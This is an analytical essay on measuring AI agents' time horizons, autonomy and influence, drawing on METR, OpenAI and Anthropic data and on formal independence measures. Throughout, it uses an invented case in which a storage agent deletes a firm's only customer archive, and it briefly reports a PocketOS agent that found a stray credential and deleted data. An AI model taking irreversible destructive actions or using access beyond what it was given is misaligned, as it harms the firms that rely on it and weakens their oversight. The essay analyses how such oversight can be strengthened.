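Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *b*. Suppose *h* is five hours and *b* is 1, to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 75 minutes, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because those would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken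 tasks could distort the result.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows what kind of task an agent will attempt can therefore often predict its success better than they could from the horizon alone.

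The people METR times also know very little about the project they work on. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. This matters for the storage agent because it made a mistake that a newcomer might make. An engineer who had been at the firm for years might have recognised the customer archive immediately.

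### The newest values and how far to trust them

Horizons grew faster in 2026 than even some METR staff expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test such a model. In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

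In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary from the news site The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the length has doubled three times from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in about eleven months, which fits that pace.

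The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it accepted that this would slightly change what it was estimating, since a horizon always depends on the mix of tasks. In March, METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the human timings were probably also inflating the best models' horizons. METR estimated that correcting for these errors would cut those horizons by around 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce a 12-hour horizon to a little over eight hours.

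Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. This affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons among recent ones, whose time horizons are far above half an hour.

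A larger limitation is that the tasks with the longest track record all have answers a program can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and agents did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

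### Capability as a boundary

Some researchers use "autonomy" for a measure of this kind. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) places tasks from many benchmarks on one scale of complexity and defines an agent's autonomy as "the performance frontier across tasks of increasing complexity". An assessor can find that frontier by choosing a minimum success rate and identifying the most complex class of tasks on which the agent still reaches it.

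Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple tasks, 85% of moderate ones and 60% of hard ones. If the minimum success rate is 80%, its boundary is at moderate tasks, but if the minimum is 50%, the same agent's boundary is at hard ones. The right minimum depends on how much damage a failure would do, which varies by job, so a published boundary is of little use to a firm whose failures would do more damage than the tester assumed.

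Wang and colleagues also examined which kinds of work the benchmarks cover. They used language models to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet those fields made up just 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. They attribute this to testers preferring tasks that are easy to state and check. Deciding which customer records a firm must keep is closer to management or law than to programming, so the firm in the storage case could have learned little from a high score on today's benchmarks.

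### Research tasks completed without help

OpenAI measures its agents on work that its own researchers give them, and it published new estimates in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

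An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), also covers tasks that agents completed with help. Over the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

These percentages are much lower than a time horizon of a working week would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data through a general benchmark index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The two kinds of figure measure different things, however. METR's tasks are cleaner, and OpenAI's unaided figure presumably excludes any run in which a researcher stepped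 in, even if the agent would have succeeded anyway. The exact ratios are also uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The benchmarks seem to give a fair picture of progress on well-specified technical work but overstate how much ordinary work an agent can take over.

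### Why ability is not independence

A time horizon can't measure independence, because METR gives every agent the same independence during a test. Nobody approves the agent's commands, so an agent that fails a task has acted just as independently as one that passes. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person five hours may take an agent only about an hour.

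In the storage case, the agent would have the same time horizon whether the engineer set deletions to manual or automatic approval, yet that setting accounts for four fifths of the risk. A test also has no real-world consequences, as Anthropic points out. If the scoring program only checks that the storage bill has fallen by 20%, an agent that destroys the customer records would get full marks.

OpenAI's unaided figures depend on researchers' behavior as well as the agents' abilities, because they come from real work in which researchers could step in whenever they liked. If researchers often interrupted agents that were doing fine in March but had learned not to by October, the unaided share would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. The share could also have changed because researchers handed over different tasks. Better agents are probably the main reason the share doubled in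 seven months, but the figures don't show how much of the increase they account for.

### What people let agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured what agents did in use rather than what they were capable of doing. It sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, the interface that other firms' software uses to reach its models. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to join them into sessions, so it had to judge each action in isolation. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

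For Claude Code, the basic unit is the turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and almost every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Only the longest turns grew, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

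It has since declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this is because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in who was using the product, and for what, could also have contributed to the earlier rise. The claim that agents are working alone for longer is accurate for only a very small share of turns.

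Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher rate of interruptions also follows partly from how the product works, because a user who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

The heaviest users may also be unusual. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between novices and veterans may therefore reflect the difference between casual users and enthusiasts, rather than a general effect of experience.

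Agents also limit their own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to request missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). The PocketOS agent also lacked a working credential, but it searched for one and found the stray token.

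In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, people had already received enough help to continue alone. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, so a question from the agent isn't always a sign of good judgment.

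In the API sample, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, because complex tasks offer more opportunities for unforeseen errors.

### Risk and autonomy scores from a model

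Anthropic couldn't have people read a million customer records, for reasons of privacy as well as scale, so it had Claude rate each tool call. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. On the autonomy scale, a low score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions and a high one that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores:

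| Cluster of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions were low-risk, but their autonomy varied widely. Few clusters were high in both risk and autonomy. Claude also classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

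Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but doesn't attach much meaning to any single value. It gave Claude no strict criteria for each level, which let the model consider factors nobody had listed but also makes a score of 6 hard to interpret. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Actual supervision is therefore probably lower than reported, although a customer may have staff who review the agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

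Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions, including much of the apparent data theft, were security evaluations, and it doesn't know whether the trades took place. The sample overrepresents agents that make long sequences of calls, which partly explains why software engineering accounts for nearly half of it.

The autonomy score for routine system checks may also be misleading. A scheduled check that follows steps someone wrote in advance is closer to automation than to autonomy. Claude may have scored whether a person was absent when the check ran, without considering whether a person had chosen the action earlier.

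Averaging is the most serious limitation for someone investigating a loss. The storage agent's deletion would probably have been grouped with other actions that clear out old files, and that cluster would have a low average risk because nearly all such deletions are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure deployments at the frontier, and it had to leave out clusters with too few actions or customers.

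Later data on supervision is incomplete. Another Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a useful outside check on method. It combines Claude Code activity records with data from the code-hosting site GitHub, and defines a turn as the span between one human input and the next.

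OpenAI's September figures show more clearly how much agent work people can watch. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Even if its researchers had spent all their time watching agents, one at a time, they would have seen less than a third of the work.

### Metrics from a log

A firm with its own logs doesn't need a model to guess how much people were involved, provided that the logs record who chose and who approved each action. Several simple metrics are available. "Initiative rate" and "autonomy score" have no standard formulas, so anyone who reports them should give the definition. The following ones match the definition of autonomy used so far:

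- Initiative rate: the share of actions that the agent chose, as opposed to actions that a person specified.
- Autonomy score: the share of actions that no person chose or approved.
- Interventions: the number of times a person corrected, stopped or redirected the agent, or answered a question it needed answered. A plain approval doesn't count.
- Completion within *k* interventions: the share of all tasks that the agent finished with *k* interventions or fewer.

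When *k* is 0, the last of these is the kind of unaided figure OpenAI reports. Larger values of *k* show how much a little help improves the result.

Suppose the firm in the invented storage case examines ten tasks, including the one that destroyed the archive. The log contains 200 actions. Users specified 20 and the agent chose the other 180. People approved 60 of the agent's choices by hand, which leaves 120 actions that no person specified or approved. Five tasks ran without intervention, and the log marks all five as complete. Three needed one intervention each and were also complete. The remaining two needed four interventions each, and the agent finished only one of them.

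| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative rate | 180 / 200 | 0.90 |
| Autonomy score | 120 / 200 | 0.60 |
| Interventions per task | (3 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 10 | 1.1 |
| Completed with no intervention | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |
| Completed with at most 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| Completed with at most 4 | 9 / 10 | 0.90 |

The agent's completion rates depend on how the firm defines success. If the firm defines it by the size of the saving, the archive task counts as one of the five unaided successes, because the agent cut the bill by 20% without help. But this was the firm's worst run, and reclassifying it as a failure lowers the three completion rates to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80.

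The autonomy score has a different weakness. It counts an approval as oversight even if nobody reads the request. Suppose 80 of the 120 unapproved actions were deletions, and the engineer switches deletions to manual approval but clicks "yes" to all 80 without looking. The autonomy score falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but the agent deletes exactly the same files. An auditor could look for careless approvals by checking how long each one took and how often the approver refused. A stronger test is to plant an occasional request that any attentive approver would reject.

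Counting actions also gives every action the same weight. If only two of the 200 actions were irreversible, the archive deletion and one other, and nobody approved either, the score for irreversible actions is 1, although the overall score is 0.60. The count also depends on how the log divides the work, because an agent can delete a thousand files with one command or a thousand. An assessor would do better to report irreversible actions separately than to look for a perfect average.

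Turn duration avoids the problem of counting but depends on how fast the agent runs. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took up all the time in a 40-minute turn, the same turn would last 16 minutes in that mode, with the same actions and the same lack of supervision. Splitting work among several agents that run at once also shortens turns. A team that tracked only turn length could therefore mistake a switch to a faster service for a drop in its agents' autonomy.

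A low number of interventions is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the agent rarely needed help or that nobody was watching. Evaluators can tell these apart by looking at outcomes alongside interventions. Anthropic tracked both for its staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled.

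### Can agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes from these two trends, and from the gap between METR's five hours and its own turn durations, that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but the claim deserves testing on its merits.

The comparison with METR's figure is weak support, because five hours of human work and 42 minutes of running time might not be far apart if the agent works several times faster than a person. The smooth growth in turn length is also ambiguous, since it would look much the same whether users were catching up with what the models could already do or growing careless.

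The figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence, since success improved as people stepped in less, but they still have gaps. The success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the intervention count is an average per session, and Claude did the judging. The staff presumably also know the tool's weaknesses well, since their company built it. The models improved over those months too, which could explain both trends even if the models had no unused ability at any given moment.

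OpenAI's data suggests the opposite for longer tasks. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, many might have failed without one. Some of that help was probably unnecessary, and the share of tasks that agents finish alone has been rising quickly. But the October figure of 35% for this band is well below what most employers would accept for work that nobody checks.

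Much of the disagreement is about what "handle" means. A firm should let an agent act without approval if the approval would cost more than the losses it prevents. The storage engineer would have caught a mistaken deletion with probability 0.8. If *m* is the chance that a proposed deletion is a mistake, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of asking her, then asking is worthwhile when

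0.8 × *m* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent can ask a user for approval before it deletes a file. In this invented example, asking costs $1 of the user's time, and the user catches 80% of mistaken deletions. If the file has a backup, a mistake might cost $10 to fix, so asking is worthwhile only if more than one deletion in eight is a mistake. If the file is the only copy of the customer records, a mistake might cost $100,000, so asking is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 80,000 is a mistake. An agent that is wrong once in a hundred deletions can therefore delete backed-up files on its own but shouldn't delete the customer records without approval.

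So the overhang may well exist for the many actions that are easy to undo. This supports Anthropic's advice against requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic recommends instead making sure that people can intervene when it matters. That works for a long programming session, but it couldn't have saved PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds. Actions like that one need approval beforehand.

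A time horizon can't determine where the line falls, because it gives neither *L* nor the value of *m* for a particular kind of action. A company could come closer by randomly assigning similar tasks to manual or automatic approval, in an environment where it can restore anything the agents destroy, and comparing the work completed, the time people spent and the damage done. None of the studies described here did this. Anthropic's users chose their own settings, and they probably chose automatic approval more often for work they already considered safe.

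## Calculating an agent's independence and its influence on outcomes

An agent's independence is how little outside variables, such as the people and data around it, determine what it does. Its influence is how much its actions change the world. A log can show how many of an agent's actions nobody approved, but that count doesn't measure either quantity. A system can have one without the other, though people often merge them. A timed bomb has a great deal of influence and no independence, because whoever set the timer decided what it would do. A program that plays chess against itself on an isolated computer has a great deal of independence and no influence, because nobody chooses its moves and nothing outside the computer depends on them.

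### Independence in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed a measure of independence that uses information theory. Uncertainty there comes in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

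*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows *Y*.

If a system runs itself, its present state should be a good guide to its next one. Bertschinger and colleagues turn this idea into two measures. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, write them out for a system with state Sₙ and an environment with state Eₙ at step *n*:

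A* = *I*(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A₀ = *I*(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

A* is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state, and it suits a system that controls its surroundings. A₀ is the information that the present state adds for someone who already knows the environment's state, and it suits a system that can't affect its surroundings. Ingel and colleagues also isolate the "unique" information, which the system's state supplies by itself and the environment's state doesn't also supply.

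Four invented agents show how these measures behave. Each agent either deletes or keeps a batch of files every night, and a user sends it one instruction beforehand.

| What the agent does | User's instructions | A* | A₀ | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys "delete" or "keep" | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys "delete" or "keep" | Alternate every night | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates by itself and ignores the user | Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
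| Obeys "same as last night" or "switch" | Random | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A* is misleading for the agent with alternating instructions, whose last action predicts its next one only because the user follows a pattern. A₀ is misleading for the agent that obeys "same" or "switch". The user controls it completely, but predicting its next action requires knowing both the instruction and what the agent did the night before. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) describes such cases as synergistic, because only the system and environment together determine what happens next. Ingel and colleagues suspect that unique information is the better measure of autonomy, and in the table it singles out the one agent that ignores its user.

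That agent gets the highest possible score on all three measures, even though it is only a scheduled script, which is automated but not autonomous. The timed bomb would also score highly, because each second of its countdown follows from the previous one, whatever happens around it.

An assessor could fix this by including more of the environment's past. If the history reaches back to when somebody set the timer, the bomb's score drops to zero. But *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) points out that over a long enough history, this kind of measure may capture only random noise. An agent's memories of its surroundings originally came from those surroundings, so a measure that covers a long history counts them as outside control. The working memory of an agent that runs on a language model is mostly text it has read or generated, so its score might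 reflect little except the randomness with which it picks its words. The assessor has to decide how old an outside influence can be and still count, because the formulas don't set a limit.

### What happened when researchers computed it

Ingel and colleagues applied the measures to agents during training. In one experiment, a small neural network had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, and the researchers hid the pattern part of the time. Hiding it more than half the time forced the network to rely on memory. As one would hope from a measure of independence, A₀ then made up most of the information about the network's next state, but only a small part when the pattern was hidden less often.

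In the other experiment, an agent collected food from the corners of a five-by-five grid. Its autonomy scores fell towards the end of training as it approached the best strategy. Where food rarely vanished, the best strategy was always to go after it, so the location of the food determined where the agent went, and the unique information fell to zero.

Both settings were tiny. For the pattern task, the researchers sorted the network's memory into 15 levels and the environment had six states, which makes 1,350 possible combinations of present memory level, next memory level and environment state. They estimated each score from 600 steps. A language-model agent can be in far more states, so an assessor would have to reduce its behaviour to a few categories, such as "delete", "keep" and "ask", and the result would depend on which categories they chose.

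Observation alone also can't establish whether an agent is influencing its user or the user is influencing the agent. If the storage agent's reports affect the user's next instruction, the two will be correlated, but other causes could produce the same correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version, which uses interventions instead of observed states, for cases where the modeller knows how the parts interact. Albantakis compared the two kinds of measure on small neural networks that had evolved to follow a path, 50 for each version of the task. The observational score depended mainly on whether the task required memory, while the causal score varied considerably among networks that did the same task. She concludes that two systems can behave identically and still differ widely in autonomy.

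That conclusion has limited importance for oversight. A firm that has lost its records cares about how the agent would have responded to different instructions, and an assessor can test this by changing the instructions, without knowing the wiring. Bertschinger and colleagues raise a more troublesome issue about the boundary between system and environment. If an agent keeps notes in a file, the file could count as part of either, and counting it as part of the environment instead of the agent can lower the agent's score without changing anything the agent does.

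### Independence as prediction

Regression offers an easier route to a similar quantity. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, adapted an idea from time-series statistics, Granger causality, in which one variable "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other. His measure, G-autonomy, is the extent to which a system's own past improves the prediction of its future:

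1. Predict the system's next value from the past of the environment alone.
2. Predict it again using the system's own past as well.
3. Compare the errors. Granger measures usually express the improvement as the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances.

Suppose an assessor tries to predict how many gigabytes an agent will delete each night. The error variance is 4 when the prediction uses only the user's past requests, and 1 when it also uses the agent's own past deletions. The G-autonomy is then ln 4, or about 1.39. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality matches transfer entropy, which measures information, when the variables follow bell-shaped distributions. For such variables, this fourfold reduction in variance corresponds to exactly 1 bit.

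The regression needs less data than a table of every possible state, but it works on numbers rather than text and assumes roughly linear relationships. It also shares the main fault of A*, because a script that deletes files on a fixed schedule is very easy to predict from its own past. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth used the measure on simulated predators and found that evolution made them more autonomous, in contrast to the results for the food-collecting agent. Adaptation can evidently increase or decrease independence, depending on whether success requires following the surroundings closely.

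### Comparing the agent with its supervisor

For someone who investigates a loss, the most important part of an agent's environment is usually the person in charge of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, compare an agent with its human supervisor in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor's: 1 − *I*(Bₐ; Bₕ) / *H*(Bₐ), where Bₐ and Bₕ are the beliefs of the agent and the human.
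- Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside the supervisor's approval: 1 − *P*(the action is in the approved set). The approved set contains every action that the supervisor would choose with a probability above 1/(2*k*), where *k* is the number of available actions.
- Evaluative autonomy is how far the agent's objective differs from the supervisor's: ‖Uₐ − Uₕ‖ / max ‖U − Uₕ‖. Each U assigns every outcome a value from 0 to 1, and the bars stand for the distance between two such lists of values.
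- Social autonomy is how much of its communication the agent starts itself: *s* / (*s* + *d* + 1), where *s* is the number of messages it initiates and *d* the number that people direct it to send.

Suppose the storage agent concludes that one of four archives is unused, and over many runs it picks each archive equally often. Its beliefs then have an entropy of 2.0 bits. If knowing the engineer's beliefs reduces that entropy by 0.4 bits, the agent's epistemic autonomy is 1 − 0.4/2.0, or 0.8.

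Suppose the agent has four possible actions. The engineer would compress the archive with probability 0.50, move it to cheaper storage with probability 0.30, ask a colleague with probability 0.15 and delete it with probability 0.05. The approved set excludes actions with a probability below 1/8, so deletion is the only action outside it. If the agent deletes the archive in 90% of runs, its executive autonomy is 0.9. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two scores (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and use the product in a theorem about when accountability becomes impossible.

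The executive score has a serious problem as a measure of independence. It counts actions that the supervisor would be unlikely to choose, whether or not she had any part in them. Suppose the agent runs all night with nobody watching and happens to choose each action exactly as often as the engineer would. It deletes in 5% of runs, so its executive autonomy is only 0.05. Conversely, if it asks her before every deletion and she always agrees, its score can still be high. (A perfect copy of the supervisor doesn't always score near zero. If she has 100 options and picks 99 of them with probability 0.005 each, her copy scores 0.495.)

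Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating this score from past approvals and rejections, which would make it reflect actual supervision more closely. But an agent with automatic approval generates no such data.

Epistemic autonomy has a related fault, because mutual information measures how far beliefs vary together, not who influenced whom. If the agent and the engineer each read the same list of files and separately reached the same conclusions, the score could be 0, although she had no effect on what the agent believed. Evaluative autonomy measures disagreement about goals, so an agent that shares all its supervisor's goals scores 0 even if it works unsupervised. Only the social score directly counts what the agent starts without direction, and it behaves oddly in small samples, since an agent that sends a single message on its own initiative scores 0.5.

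The multiplication also depends on how Tibebu and Shemtaga model an agent, which follows a human-aligned policy some of the time and its own policy the rest. They use executive autonomy as the share of time it follows its own policy, which is hard to accept because that share generally differs from the probability of an unapproved action. The unsupervised agent that acts like the engineer follows its own policy all the time, so its share is 1, but its executive autonomy is 0.05. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups of people and agents used randomly generated profiles, so they confirm, as Tibebu and Shemtaga say, that the mathematics is internally consistent, but not that the scores describe real systems.

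The profile is still useful as a measure of how far an agent diverges from its supervisor. A firm can treat a high score as a warning that the agent believes, does or aims at things its supervisor wouldn't expect. The profile doesn't show whether anyone was involved in a particular action, so the firm has to get that from its logs.

### Average effects and their baselines

The simplest measure of influence is the average causal effect. It compares the probability of an outcome when somebody sets an action by hand with its probability under a baseline action:

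effect = *P*(loss | do(agent performs the task)) − *P*(loss | do(baseline))

The "do" marks an intervention.

In the invented storage case, suppose the firm loses its records with probability 0.35 if the agent does the task. If nobody does it, the probability is 0.01, because disks sometimes fail. If an employee does it, the probability is 0.10. The agent's effect is therefore to raise the probability of loss by 0.34 compared with leaving the files alone, and by 0.25 compared with giving the job to an employee.

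Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A manager deciding whether to cut the storage bill at all needs the 0.34. If the firm has to cut the bill anyway, the employee is the better baseline. People in a dispute have an incentive to pick the baseline that favors them, and a vendor will probably prefer the employee. An agent's effect is therefore close to meaningless when reported without its baseline.

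The agent's effect depends just as much on the arrangement around it. If the agent had to ask the engineer first, she would stop four fifths of the mistaken deletions. The probability of loss would fall to roughly 0.08, slightly below the employee's 0.10, so the agent would go from harmful to slightly protective compared with the employee. Tibebu and Shemtaga define causal effect using the absolute value of the difference, which shows whether an agent changed the outcome but not whether it made the outcome better or worse.

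An average effect can also be zero when an agent has large effects in both directions. Suppose an agent notices a failing disk and prevents a loss at one firm in ten, but causes a loss at another one in ten. Its average effect is zero, although it changes the outcome for a fifth of the firms.

### Empowerment

Average causal effect describes what a particular action does. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, describes how much an agent could do with the actions available to it. As Heitzig and Potham (2026) explain in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that result, meaning the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

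empowerment = max *I*(action; resulting state)

If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four different results, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the actions have the same result, only three different results remain, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four actions have the same result, its empowerment is 0. A timed bomb that can only explode has a single action, so its empowerment is also 0, however large its causal effect.

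Heitzig and Potham describe the outcomes in this measure as states of the world, while Albantakis describes them as what the agent later senses. The difference matters for an agent with poor feedback. If every command returned only the word "done", an agent could destroy or save an archive and still have no empowerment in Albantakis's version. The version based on states of the world is therefore better for assessing potential damage.

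Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear connection with the ability to achieve goals. An agent that can give a file any of four names has 2 bits, while one that can either delete or keep the customer records has only 1. They propose a different measure, which they designed for people whose power an AI system might affect. For every goal a person might have, one estimates the probability *C* that she could attain it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then:

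power = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all the goals)

The square reflects a preference for reliability. If we ignore the discount, a manager who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If she could reach each of them only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power would be 0 bits.

An assessor can use this measure to express how much power an agent took from the people around it. Suppose the manager of the storage firm could attain eight goals for certain, and four of them required the customer records. The deletion reduces her power from 3 bits to 2. However, the result depends on which goals the assessor lists. If the list left out the four that needed the records, the measure would show no loss. The measure improves on empowerment by counting goals, but it gives every goal the same weight, so it doesn't show which goals matter most.

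### Would it have acted differently?

A system can have plenty of options and use them blindly. The causal test for agents, from the 2022 paper *Discovering Agents*, checks whether its influence is directed at anything. Would the system have acted differently if its actions had had different effects? MacDermott and colleagues explain how to put this into a causal model. Each ordinary variable gets a companion, a "mechanism" variable, which specifies how the ordinary one depends on its causes. For the storage agent, one mechanism is its policy for choosing deletions and another is the way deletions affect the bill. A tester could proceed as follows:

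1. Record how often the agent deletes files when deletion lowers the bill.
2. Change the pricing to a flat fee, so that deletion saves nothing, and give the agent a chance to adapt by showing it the new prices or retraining it.
3. Record how often it deletes files now.

If the agent deletes much less, this is evidence that it was deleting files to lower the bill. The tester can then vary another consequence, such as whether the archive has a backup. If the agent deletes just as often with or without one, the risk of losing data probably had no effect on its choice. For the firm, this would be more useful than a general agency score, because it identifies the consequence that the agent failed to take into account.

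MacDermott and colleagues distinguish interventions that come early enough for a system to adapt its policy from those that come too late. If the tester secretly changed the price after the agent had chosen, even a perfectly goal-directed agent would behave as before. A failed test may therefore mean only that the agent didn't notice the change. Some criteria identify decisions and goals exactly, but they hold for ideal game-theoretic players, which present-day agents are not.

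The bomb fails this test because it explodes on time whether or not that would achieve anything. Its maker would pass, because he would redesign a bomb that didn't work. A chess program that learns would also pass if a rule change led it to play differently, even though it has no influence outside its computer. An obedient agent can pass too, by adapting its actions to serve its user's goal. The test therefore identifies behaviour that depends on its consequences, but an agent can behave this way with very little independence.

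### Influence across society

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine the combined effect of many organisations handing work to AI systems. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and cooperation. If AI systems supplied most of the labour, people could lose influence even though each system did what its owner asked. They compare this risk to the situation in states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to citizens than states funded by taxes.

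To detect this, they propose indicators for each area:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP as a separate category; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; scale of unsupervised AI spending |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are |
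| Politics | Complexity of legislation; role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms |

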